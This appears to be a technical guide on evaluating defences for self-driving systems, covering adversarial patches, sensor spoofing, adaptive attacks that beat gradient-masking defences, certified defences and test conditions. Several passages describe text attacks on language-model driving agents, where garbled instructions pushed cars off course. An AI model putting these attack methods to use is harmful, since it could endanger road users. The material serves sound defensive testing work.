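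Driving systems built on language models can also be attacked through text. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard that checks each manoeuvre proposed by such a model against traffic rules and the recent movements of other road users. If the manoeuvre breaks a rule, GuardAD prompts the model again with a written explanation of the problem. The tests used a benchmark of accident scenes, and a GPT model judged whether each answer would lead to an accident. DriveLM, the driving model, had an accident rate of 64% without a safeguard and 36% with GuardAD. Under three attacks, one designed for chatbots and two for driving models, the rate with GuardAD rose to between 51% and 53%, while the rates with three rival safeguards were 70% or more. The increases under attack are all whole numbers of percentage points, which is odd for averages over ten repetitions, so differences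 of a point or two between attacks deserve no weight.

GuardAD's advantage depended more on the type of danger. Without any attack, SafeAuto, a rival safeguard that enforces fixed traffic rules, cut rule violations by 56% but failures caused by other road users' sudden movements by only 10%. GuardAD cut them by 74% and 66% respectively. SafeAuto would therefore look much better in a benchmark with many red lights than in one where other drivers cut in, which an attacker driving another car can do deliberately.

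*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on the text input of two NVIDIA Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning. The models largely ignored malicious instructions in clean, well-formed text, so a tester who tried only those would have called both models fairly robust. They were far more vulnerable to harmless instructions with scrambled words, odd capitals or wrong letters. In closed-loop simulation, this garbled text pushed the car off its normal course in 72% of runs with the older model and 48% with the newer one.

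In open-loop tests, an attacker with repeated tries changed the overall meaning of the newer model's reasoning in 42% of scenes, compared with 84% for the older model. The newer model more often produced no reasoning at all, in 8.8% of scenes against 4.7%, but with 195 scenes that is roughly 17 against 9, so the difference could be chance. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried a defence that removes symbols from the text and replaces misspelt words with the nearest ones from a short list before the model reads it. This cut the attack's success rate against the older model's reasoning from 84% to 43%. The defence does nothing about attacks through the camera, and it wasn't designed to stop a well-spelt instruction with a harmful meaning.

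New attacks can also make a whole set of defences obsolete. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between two images taken side by side. They used simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. On one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a test in a driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. State-of-the-art defences were ineffective, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed a new one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to find and suppress false depths. A benchmark assembled in August 2026 could have missed this attack even if it included every published patch attack.

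### Selecting the set

A team can start by listing the routes by which an attacker could influence the driving system, then cross out those its threat model excludes. For each remaining route, it should choose at least two dissimilar attacks. The table gives an example pair for each route.

| Route | One attack | An unlike attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object surface | Noisy computed patch | Natural-looking picture |
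| Light | Projected image of a sign | Flickering light that puts stripes in the camera image |
| Sound | Vibration that blurs the camera image | Vibration that upsets a motion sensor |
| Electromagnetic signal | Interference with the camera's electronics | False radar echoes |
| LiDAR | False points that form an object | Jamming that hides real objects |
| Positioning | Slow drift of the apparent position | Sudden loss of the satellite signal |
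| Shared data | An invented vehicle | A small shift of a real vehicle |
| Other road users' manoeuvres | Abrupt cut-in | Gradual squeeze towards the edge of the lane |
| Text | Clear but malicious instruction | Garbled harmless instruction |
| Image data inside the car | Change recomputed for each frame | One fixed change for all frames |

The last route requires the attacker to break into the system. These digital attacks take few resources to run and are common in research, but they don't belong in the main result if the threat model excludes intruders.

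Two attacks count as different if a defence could plausibly stop one and miss the other, which depends on how the defence works. The patch's appearance matters most when testing a program that looks for patches, while a sudden change and a slow one are more useful for testing a check that compares successive frames. Earlier results can help to identify duplicates. In APDE, the improvements against T-SEA and AdvPatch differed by less than 7 points for each of six defences, so using both adds work but little information. NAPGuard's improvements against AdvPatch and DM-NAP differed by almost 38 points, so those two are a better pair. Attacks that use the same method for different goals can also count as different. With shared data, shifting a vehicle into the lane made the victim brake needlessly in 9 of 12 simulated runs, and shifting an obstacle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10.

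Each attack then needs tuning on the undefended baseline until it stops getting stronger. Chen and colleagues found that Auto-PGD, normally a more powerful method than FGSM, left their undefended stop-sign detector with an AP of 95. Withstanding this attack therefore doesn't show that a defence works. Auto-PGD as the team had set it up didn't suit the stop-sign detector, but it was stronger than FGSM against a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead, where it caused an average error of 34 metres at close range, compared with 18 for FGSM.

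Two settings deserve particular attention. One is the quantity that the attack tries to maximise. Bouzidi and colleagues cut DiffusionDrive's score by 60% with an attack that aimed for unsafe trajectories, but an attack that only distorted the planner's internal features had no effect. The other is the number of optimisation steps. In a smaller experiment on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was 32% after 5 steps, about 51% after 20 and 61% after 50. The main experiments used 20, so their results somewhat understate what this attack can do. A team should plot each attack's effect against the number of steps and publish the curve with the results. If no amount of tuning makes an attack harm the undefended car, the team can report that and skip testing defences against it, because the results wouldn't separate a good defence from a useless one.

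Making each attack as strong as possible against the baseline is only a starting point, as we saw with the simpler attack on PoseGuard. It makes sense to also keep a weaker, less conspicuous version of each attack in the set. The next section covers aiming attacks at a particular defence, which takes more work.

A random patch of the same size as the computed one serves as a control. Bouzidi and colleagues counted the random patch as successful against DiffusionDrive in 45% of cases and the computed patch in 69%, although the random patch barely changed the driving score. Without the control, a reader would attribute the whole 69% to the attack.

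The team should also withhold whole families of attack from the defence's developers. A family is all attacks that share a route and a way of making the pattern or signal. Holding back some images of a familiar patch, or a new patch made by a familiar method, is a much weaker test, as Adyolo's results on AdvCloak suggest. The best families to hold out are those that lack the property the defence relies on. Someone outside the development team should prepare the attacks, and the developers should hand over a final version of the defence before anyone runs them. Once the developers have seen the results and adjusted the defence, that family is no longer held out, and the next round needs a new one. Developers will have read about most published attacks, so this rule can keep held-out patches out of training and tuning but can't stop developers from using what they have read. The difference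 between scores on familiar and held-out families is also worth reporting, since it indicates how much the defence depends on earlier exposure to an attack.

Each family of attacks adds more driving runs, so a team may want to try many patches on recorded images first and take only the most effective from each family into closed-loop tests. However, a patch with a modest effect on single images could matter more on the road, for example if it works at exactly the distance where the car has to start braking. Including one or two middling patches in the closed-loop tests would show whether this happens.

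For the stop-sign defence, only the object-surface route is in scope. The masking program looks for patch-like areas, so the families should differ mainly in appearance. The team might choose these four:

- Noisy patch: the attacker computes the colour of every pixel to hide the sign. The developers may train on this family.
- Smooth patch: the same, but with a heavy penalty on abrupt colour changes. The developers may train on this one too.
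- Natural-looking patch: an image generator produces something that could pass for a sticker or graffiti. Held out.
- Plain strips: one or two strips of a single colour, for which the attacker computes only the position, angle and shade. Held out.

The threat model allows one or two patches, so the team tunes each attack family with one patch and with two, and keeps whichever works better against the undefended car. Each family also gets a less conspicuous version, with lower contrast or a smaller area. The controls are a clean sign and a sign with a randomly coloured patch that covers the same fifth of its face. If plain strips are too weak to make the undefended car miss the stop line, the team replaces them with another held-out family before testing the defence.

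## Testing against attackers who know the defence

In the previous section, the team tuned its patches to beat an undefended car. An attacker can also buy a car, study its defence and compute a patch to beat that defence. A fixed list of attacks, however long, can't include this adaptive attack, because it is designed around the particular defence, so testing only against the list makes the defence look better than it is. Held-out attacks reduce the problem because the developers haven't trained on them, but they aren't designed around the defence either.

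### How well-tested defences failed

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how a small colour change in each pixel affects the output. A defence can spoil this signal so that the attack fails to find a harmful pattern that still exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven masked the gradient in this way, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

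A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker in several ways. Some defences include a step such as rounding, where a small change in the input either leaves the output unchanged or makes it jump. Others draw random numbers, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Under its developers' own white-box attack, a classifier with this encoding and adversarial training kept an accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth ramp in place of the encoding when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone would have kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. A black-box attack in the developers' own tests had already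 cut accuracy to 67%, which was a sign that their white-box attack was too weak, because an attacker with less information shouldn't do better.

Another defence randomly resized and padded every image. Its developers said an attack that took all the random choices into account was computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

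By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences, using only known techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an attack built for another defence, or had given the attack an objective that didn't match what an attacker needs. One of the thirteen defences blends each image with others before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63% under an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% under the developers' adaptive attack, which averaged the results of several failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues call such a small gap a red flag. When they instead included the blending in every step of the attack's search, accuracy fell to 44%, about the same as the network's accuracy without the defence.

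### Defences that RobustBench excludes

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, tried to make such tests routine. They run a public leaderboard for image classifiers and test every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack that needs no tuning. A fixed set is only reliable if the gradients are usable, so the rules exclude three kinds of defence:

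- Classifiers with zero gradients, for example because they round their inputs. Attacks that do without gradients are weaker, and a smooth substitute has to be designed for each defence.
- Classifiers that use random numbers. Averaging often helps the attacker but may not be enough, and the same image can get different answers in different runs.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image. Computing a gradient through all its steps is very difficult or very expensive.

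These rules make sense for a leaderboard, but they would exclude many of the defences researchers propose for cars. AdROD draws new random numbers for every frame, and DIFFender uses a randomised image generator. The stop-sign team's masking program makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, and that step has no usable gradient. Anyone building a driving benchmark that covers such defences has to plan for a custom attack on each one.

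AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a defence that satisfies the rules. Against one classifier, AutoAttack's black-box attack worked much better than its white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues took this as a warning sign and restarted the black-box attack from 30 random points instead of one, which cut accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### Building an adaptive attack

Testers start by writing down what the defence relies on. The masking program relies on its network giving patch pixels a high score, on masking every pixel above a threshold, and on the detector still recognising the sign with those pixels missing. A patch could defeat it by scoring just under the threshold. It could also make the network give the sign's own lettering and edges a high score, so that the program masks them and hides the sign from the detector. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure even without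 an attack designed to cause it. In photographs of printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches.

The tester then puts the defence inside the attack's objective. In the notation of the first section, the search becomes

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,r}\Big[L\big(f(g_r(A(x,p,t)))\big)\Big]$$

where $P$ is the set of patches the threat model allows and $g_r$ is the defence running with random numbers $r$. As before, $A$ pastes in the patch, $f$ is the detector and $L$ is its confidence. This objective covers both ways of defeating the masking program, because either one lowers the detector's final confidence.

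Simple attack objectives usually work best. One of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues studied had a separate detector for each class, and its developers tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the network outputs. Targeting only that detector reduced the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

If the defence uses random numbers, each step of the search should average the gradient over many draws:

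$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_r[L_r(p)]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_p L_{r_i}(p)$$

Here $L_{r_i}$ is the detector's confidence when the defence runs with the $i$-th draw of random numbers. Tramèr and colleagues tested this averaging on a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The defence's accuracy was 35% when each step of the attack used one draw and 15% when each step averaged over 40. The masking program draws no random numbers, so the team can skip the averaging over $r$.

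Where a step has no usable gradient, the tester runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when working back from the output to the pixels. For JPEG compression, treating the output as equal to the input is enough. For the masking program, the team could replace the threshold with a steep curve, so that the mask over a pixel darkens gradually as its score rises. The tester uses the smooth function only in the backward calculation, because Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both directions made the attack far weaker or useless.

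An attacker who knows the defence can still use a patch made without that knowledge. The result for the highest knowledge level should therefore come from the most effective permitted patch made at any level.

### Checking that the attack works

If an adaptive attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is poor. The following checks help tell the two apart, and are adapted from Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of masked gradients and from Tramèr and colleagues' practice.

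| Check on the stop-sign patch | Result to expect from a sound attack |
|---|---|
| More optimisation steps and more starting points | Success rises, then levels off |
| A larger patch | Success rises, and reaches 100% when the patch covers the whole sign |
| Many small steps instead of one large one | At least as much success |
| Many random patches | No success where the computed patch fails |
| A black-box attack | No more success than the white-box attack |
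| A patch computed without regard to the defence | Clearly less success than the adaptive patch |

A patch over the whole sign would violate the threat model, so its only use is to test the attack. If even this patch fails, the attack probably contains a mistake.

For the black-box comparison, the team can try patches computed on other detectors and an attack that uses only the detector's confidence scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents one such attack, PatchBandit, which suppressed detection in 77.5% of its tests. PatchBandit computes a separate patch for each image, so its patches may not work from other distances. But if it hides the sign in frames where the white-box patch fails, the white-box search has missed patches that work in those frames.

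Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. Their main concern is randomised defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist but describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

The result also depends on the skill and persistence of the testers, so they should report their effort, including the number of steps and restarts, the computing time, the working days and the ideas that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually present only the final, successful attack, so readers can't learn how anyone found it. It also helps to say who designed the attack, since developers have little reason to keep trying once their defence has survived a few attempts.

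### Adaptive tests in driving research

Of the eight papers with defences in the 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues, only three included an adaptive test. One team applied existing attacks to its defence model. Another attacked the camera and the LiDAR at once to get past a check that compares them. The third designed attacks around its defences' assumption about the gaps that solid objects leave in a LiDAR point cloud. All three teams concluded that their defences held. These results are only weak evidence, because the developers of most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also run adaptive tests. The test with existing attacks is the weakest of the three, because it repeats a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues often found.

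Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the nine uncertified defences in their patch benchmark, APDE, and concluded that such attacks can "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS, which flattens areas of abrupt colour change, was too once the attack also rewarded smooth patches. PAD was largely unaffected, while DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well. NutNet had the highest average precision against ordinary patches and DIFFender the lowest, yet NutNet was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A ranking based on a fixed list of attacks can therefore mislead people choosing a defence.

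Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its random numbers. This attacker copies the part of AdROD that generates detectors, uses it to generate some, and computes a patch against those and the undefended detector together. The table shows the share of stop-sign images in which the patch succeeded.

| Detectors used to compute the patch | Success against undefended detector | Success against AdROD |
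|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector only | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Undefended and 2 generated | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Undefended and 10 generated | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust, and that a patch is harder to compute when it has to work on more detectors. But an attacker with ten generated detectors can ignore eight of them, so the best attack with ten can't be worse than the best attack with two. The ten-detector patch also did badly against the undefended detector, even though it was optimised to fool that detector too. This suggests that the search failed, so the table is weak evidence of what a better search would achieve. A better test would start the ten-detector search from the two-detector patch and continue until its success rate stops rising. Until someone has done this, 25.7% is best read as a lower bound on what a strong attacker can achieve on these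 images.

Wu and colleagues also added a term to the attack objective that rewards agreement between the generated detectors, because AdROD treats disagreement as a sign of attack. The patch became less successful at every weight they tried for this term. The term therefore doesn't help the attacker, who can leave it out. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms unless they are necessary. Both of Wu and colleagues' adaptive attacks rely on gradients, so a comparison with a score-only attack would be useful.

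Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their detector, AD2, against adaptive attacks. They argue that such attacks would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for an attacker who wants to control individual pixels from the roadside, but it doesn't apply to the digital false objects, and the blur and interference attacks may not need much precision. An attacker with a copy of AD2 could try a few dozen volumes, frequencies and timings and keep any that disturb the driving without raising an alarm.

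AD2's perfect test score doesn't resolve the objection, because the detector had trained on the same three types of attack. Sahu and colleagues simulated the attacks by altering images, so an adaptive test would take fairly little work. A tester could search over the strength and timing of the simulated blur without first checking whether a loudspeaker could produce it. If AD2 still caught every attack, the argument about physical difficulty would be unnecessary. If some got through, the next step would be to try their settings on a real camera.

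The difficulty of carrying out an attack in the physical world is even less reason to trust a defence when the attack uses a printed pattern. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world.

### When a defence is only hard to attack

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's good result to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes the gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Both explanations are about why an attacker's search might fail, so a patch that beats the defence could still exist. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so a thousand steps on a single image would take more than eight hours, and few researchers would run the search for that long.

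A defence that is merely hard to optimise against shouldn't count as robust. Making attacks harder is usually worthwhile in security, but it helps less here because a patch needs computing only once, whereas a burglar has to pick each lock. Anyone can then print copies of the patch, and they may work on every car with the same software. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds to compute instead of one, robustness "*has not increased*". This seems right for printed patches, because the attacker has weeks to prepare and search methods improve while the car is in service. The tester can report that the defence withstood a stated amount of search on a stated date.

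A tester can also check whether a defence is hard to attack only because its gradients are hard to use. For PAD, the tester would replace the large segmentation model with a smaller one that has usable gradients, compute a patch against this substitute and try it on the real defence. If the patch works, PAD's resistance came from masked gradients.

Secret random numbers are a better reason for a defence to resist attack, because the attacker can't work them out even with unlimited computing power. But a patch only has to work for most draws of those numbers, so averaging over draws is very important in a test of AdROD.

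Jedi detects patches by their visual disorder and Zmask by unusually strong activity inside the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that patches without these properties do less harm, so an attacker who removes them to evade the defence also weakens the attack. Wu and colleagues' results for stop signs partly support this. Making a noisy patch smooth cut its success against the undefended detector from 73% to 38%. But with Jedi, the noisy patch still succeeded 66% of the time, and the smooth patch succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% without a defence. An attacker has little need to adapt to a defence that fails this often, so benchmarks should report the final success rate of adaptive attacks, not only the change from the ordinary attack.

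### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence's guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on copies of the image, each with everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line blanked out. It then merges duplicate boxes without losing the protection that masking provides. A separate procedure checks, for each object, whether detection is guaranteed against any attacker within the threat model, including one who knows the defence.

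The guarantee covers only objects that pass this check, and only patches within the assumed size and number. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions an attack on certified defences called the "Shadow Attack". A valid proof still holds within its assumptions, so a tester should look for realistic attacks outside them. A certificate for one patch would not be enough for the stop-sign team, whose threat model allows two.

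When Zheng and colleagues compared certified and uncertified defences on the YOLOv3 detector, adding a second patch lowered the average precision of ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, only from 69.2 to 68.9, while that of NutNet, an uncertified one, fell from 87.4 to 84.0. They give no certified results for three patches, and note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The comparison favours the uncertified defences, because the patches came from T-SEA, an attack that isn't adapted to any defence. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's score a lot, but couldn't lower the certified part of ObjectSeeker's score. The comparison doesn't show how large that part is.

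Stop signs are hard for ObjectSeeker to defend because a mask that hides a patch on the sign also hides much of the sign. In Wu and colleagues' tests, three noisy patches succeeded against ObjectSeeker in 60% to 76% of images, and against the undefended detector in 70% to 85%. These results are consistent with ObjectSeeker's proof, which applies only to objects that have a certificate.

A certificate gives a lower limit on how often the detector finds the sign under the worst permitted patch, and the best attack so far gives an upper limit. Suppose the detector is certified to find the sign in 40% of frames, whatever permitted patch is on it, and finds it in 70% under the best attack so far. The true figure for the worst permitted patch is then between 40% and 70%. Without the certificate, it could be anywhere from zero to 70%. Stronger attacks and better proofs can narrow the range.

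## Choosing roads, traffic, weather and speed

Even a patch designed to beat a particular defence works better in some conditions than in others. It may hide a sign from a fast car at dusk but have no effect on a slow one at noon. A benchmark therefore specifies condition cells, each a combination of road, traffic, weather, light and speed. If there are only a few cells, or they are too similar, the results won't reliably predict how well the defence works in other driving conditions.

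### What each condition changes

Speed determines how many camera frames show the sign while the car can still stop for it. Suppose the detector first finds a clean sign when the car is $d$ metres from the stop line, the camera delivers $f$ frames a second, and the car brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$. Ignoring processing delays, the number of useful frames is

$$N=\frac{f}{v}\left(d-\frac{v^{2}}{2a}\right)$$

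With a distance of 45 metres, 20 frames a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car has 148 useful frames at 20 km/h, 53 at 40 km/h and 12 at 60 km/h. If a patch had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, the sign would be hidden in every useful frame 0.4% of the time at 40 km/h and 28% of the time at 60 km/h. Real frames aren't independent, since a patch that works in one frame usually works in the next, but a fast approach still gives the detector fewer chances. If $N$ is negative, the car can't stop in time even for a sign with no patch.

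Light and weather change the colours and contrast that reach the camera, which can weaken a patch or make the sign harder to find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, measured how well a YOLO detector found cars in simulated traffic. In scenes where a pedestrian suddenly crossed, its average precision (AP) without an attack was 88 in clear conditions, 31 in rain and 7 in snow. An adversarial patch in clear conditions lowered AP to 54, so simulated snow reduced AP far more than the patch did. Li and colleagues tested weather and patches separately, so their results don't show whether snow would strengthen the patch or make it useless.

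Weather can also trigger a defence when there is no attack. Wet paint reflects headlights, and branches cast sharp shadows on signs. The stop-sign team's masking program might misidentify either as a patch and cover part of a clean sign.

Dense traffic blocks the camera's view and leaves less room to recover from a mistake. At 30 km/h, a lorry that hides the sign until the car is 25 metres away reduces the number of useful frames from 87 to 39. But traffic can also protect the car, because if a driver ahead stops at the line, the car has to stop too.

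The harm a steering error does depends on the shape of the road. An attack that makes the car steer straight ahead does no harm on a straight road. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that stops turning is about $s^2/2R$ metres off its path after $s$ metres. If the radius is 50 metres and the car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after about 9 metres, which takes less than a second at 36 km/h.

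These effects don't simply add up, because an attack can work in one situation and fail in another. Li and colleagues compared a patch with a camouflage pattern in eight situations. When the car met oncoming traffic, the patch cut the detector's AP from 84 to 38, while the camouflage hardly changed it. In right turns, the patch had no effect, but the camouflage cut the AP from 99 to 49. The average AP over all eight situations was 72 with the patch and 74 with the camouflage, which hides these differences.

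### Two driving agents on one route

All the driving results that Sahu and colleagues published with AD2, their attack detector, come from a single 1,130-metre route through Town 1 of the CARLA simulator, in dense traffic. The driving agents were Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end systems that combine cameras with LiDAR. Interfuser also has a safety controller that restricts risky actions. The attacks added blur, false objects or coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference to the camera images. They affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, which is about twice a second at 20 frames a second.

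The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.2. The table gives their scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
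|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| False objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| False objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

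Sahu and colleagues report that scores fell by up to 99%. With blur in every frame, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck 65% of the way along the route. High interference in every frame produced a similar score because the car got stuck after about 3 metres, without hitting anything.

The dense traffic made some attacks look worse than they would have on an empty road. With the stronger false objects in every frame, Transfuser hit five vehicles and ran a red light, but it averaged only 26 centimetres from the centre of its lane, compared with 23 in the clean run. If it had driven the same way with no other vehicles around, its only infraction would have been running the red light.

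Blur did more damage to both agents when it occurred more often. The other two attacks showed no such pattern. Medium interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a perfect score, while low interference at the same rate cut it to 13. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the stripes covered important parts of the image in some runs and not in others, but chance could explain the results equally well. The infraction counts are whole numbers and reproduce the scores exactly, so each entry appears to come from one run, and the difference between 100 and 60 is a single collision. Sahu and colleagues also note that the simulator has some randomness, and that a slight change in one control action can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves.

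Interfuser's clean run is an even weaker basis for comparison. The agent drove slowly, stopped needlessly and ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 runs, three of them with a perfect score. Perhaps the attacks made it less hesitant, or perhaps the clean run was unlucky. Several more clean runs would have shown which, and without them it's unclear how much most of the attacks reduced driving performance.

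One route is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Transfuser had eleven collisions under constant blur and none in the clean run, which is good evidence that constant blur is dangerous for it in heavy traffic. But one route can't show how often the same attack would cause a crash on a motorway, in rain or at a quiet junction, and it isn't enough to rank the attacks or the agents. The current version of the route's benchmark, Longest6 v2, has 36 routes in six towns, according to *CLEAR* (2026).

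The AD2 detector was tested just as narrowly. Sahu and colleagues trained it on images from one Longest6 route and tested it on the route used for the driving runs. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 attack-free ones. CyberDet, an earlier detector, classified 98.1% correctly and took 0.26 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.16 for AD2. A simple measure of image sharpness detected all the blur but none of the false objects. Fog, a dirty lens and fast turns also blur images, so a benchmark should include attack-free runs with each of them before anyone relies on AD2's perfect score. The test was also open-loop, so we can't tell from it whether the detector's alarms would have prevented any of the collisions.

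### Separate scores for separate manoeuvres

An older closed-loop test covered more kinds of driving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, trained two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD, to withstand attacks. During training, they added harmful noise to the camera images and to the signals passed between the network's perception, prediction and planning modules. They chose the noise to increase the error of the whole system, not of one part. They then attacked the systems in CARLA by adding the same noise pattern to every camera image. The table gives the driving score and the percentage of successful attempts at four tasks.

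| System | Driving score | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no attack | 39.4 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| UniAD, attack | 37.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| UniAD, attack and defence | 38.9 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| VAD, no attack | 37.7 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 25.6 |
| VAD, attack | 25.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| VAD, attack and defence | 35.4 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 22.7 |

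Separate results for each driving skill show damage that is not apparent from the driving score. The attack lowered UniAD's score by only 1.5 points, but it halved the success rate for emergency braking and cut the rate for merging by more than two thirds. Under attack, VAD never overtook or braked successfully, though it still handled a fifth of the traffic-sign cases.

It is harder to tell how much the defence helped. Zhang and colleagues report a driving score of 35.39 for the defended VAD in their table, but 26.87 in their text. The defence recovered about 80% of the loss if the first figure is right, and about 10% if the second is. The defended UniAD also braked successfully almost twice as often under attack as the original UniAD did without an attack. The extra training may have improved its driving in general, or the figure may be wrong, since the same number is also reported for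 traffic signs.

Running the defended systems without an attack would have helped to explain that result, but the closed-loop table includes no such runs. In open-loop tests on clean recordings, the defence increased UniAD's average error in the planned path from 1.08 to 1.28 metres and VAD's from 0.73 to 1.08. The defence therefore changes ordinary driving, and a closed-loop test needs to measure by how much. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on recorded images with simulated frost, snow and spatter, where it reduced the error by 0.15 metres on average, but they didn't combine these conditions with an attack.

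Both systems also drove poorly when not under attack. UniAD merged successfully in 4% of cases, so no attack could lower that rate by more than 4 percentage points. A benchmark needs a vehicle that usually succeeds when nobody attacks it.

### Bench2Drive's 220 short routes

Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, separates situations further by using 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazard, such as a car that cuts in or an accident that blocks the lane. It covers 44 types of hazard, with five routes for each. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a run officially succeeds only if the car completes the route without any infraction except driving too slowly. The benchmark also groups the hazards into five skills, according to *BLUE* (2026): merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs.

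With only one hazard on a short route, a tester can usually tell what caused a failure. But each hazard has only five routes, so the result of a single route changes the success rate for that hazard by 20 percentage points. The benchmark's 44 hazards and 23 weather conditions also make 1,012 combinations, and its 220 routes can cover at most 220 of them. If a defence fails at a snowy roadworks site, the tester can't tell from that route whether the snow or the roadworks caused the failure.

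Driving systems have improved enough for attacks on them to be informative. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Bench2Drive success rates of 16% for UniAD and 15% for VAD, compared with 73% for its own system.

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, object that Bench2Drive tests driving systems in towns they were trained in. TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, scored 84 on Bench2Drive but only 4.4 on 20 routes in Town 13, which was not in its training data. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the new town. The Town 13 routes average about 12.5 kilometres, giving the system far more time to commit infractions, and the test used a newer penalty formula. Koran and colleagues' collision rates on the official long routes are a fairer comparison. The same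 system hit other vehicles 1.21 times per kilometre in Town 12, a training town, and 1.63 times in Town 13, about a third more. Other differences between the routes may account for some of that increase.

A more direct test found no such effect. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, retrained a planner without any data from Towns 11 and 13, then ran it on the Bench2Drive routes there. Its success rate was 27.7%, compared with 24.1% for the version trained in those towns. This counts against the idea that this planner had memorised the streets, but the difference is about two routes, too small to show that leaving towns out helps. A stronger planner might behave differently.

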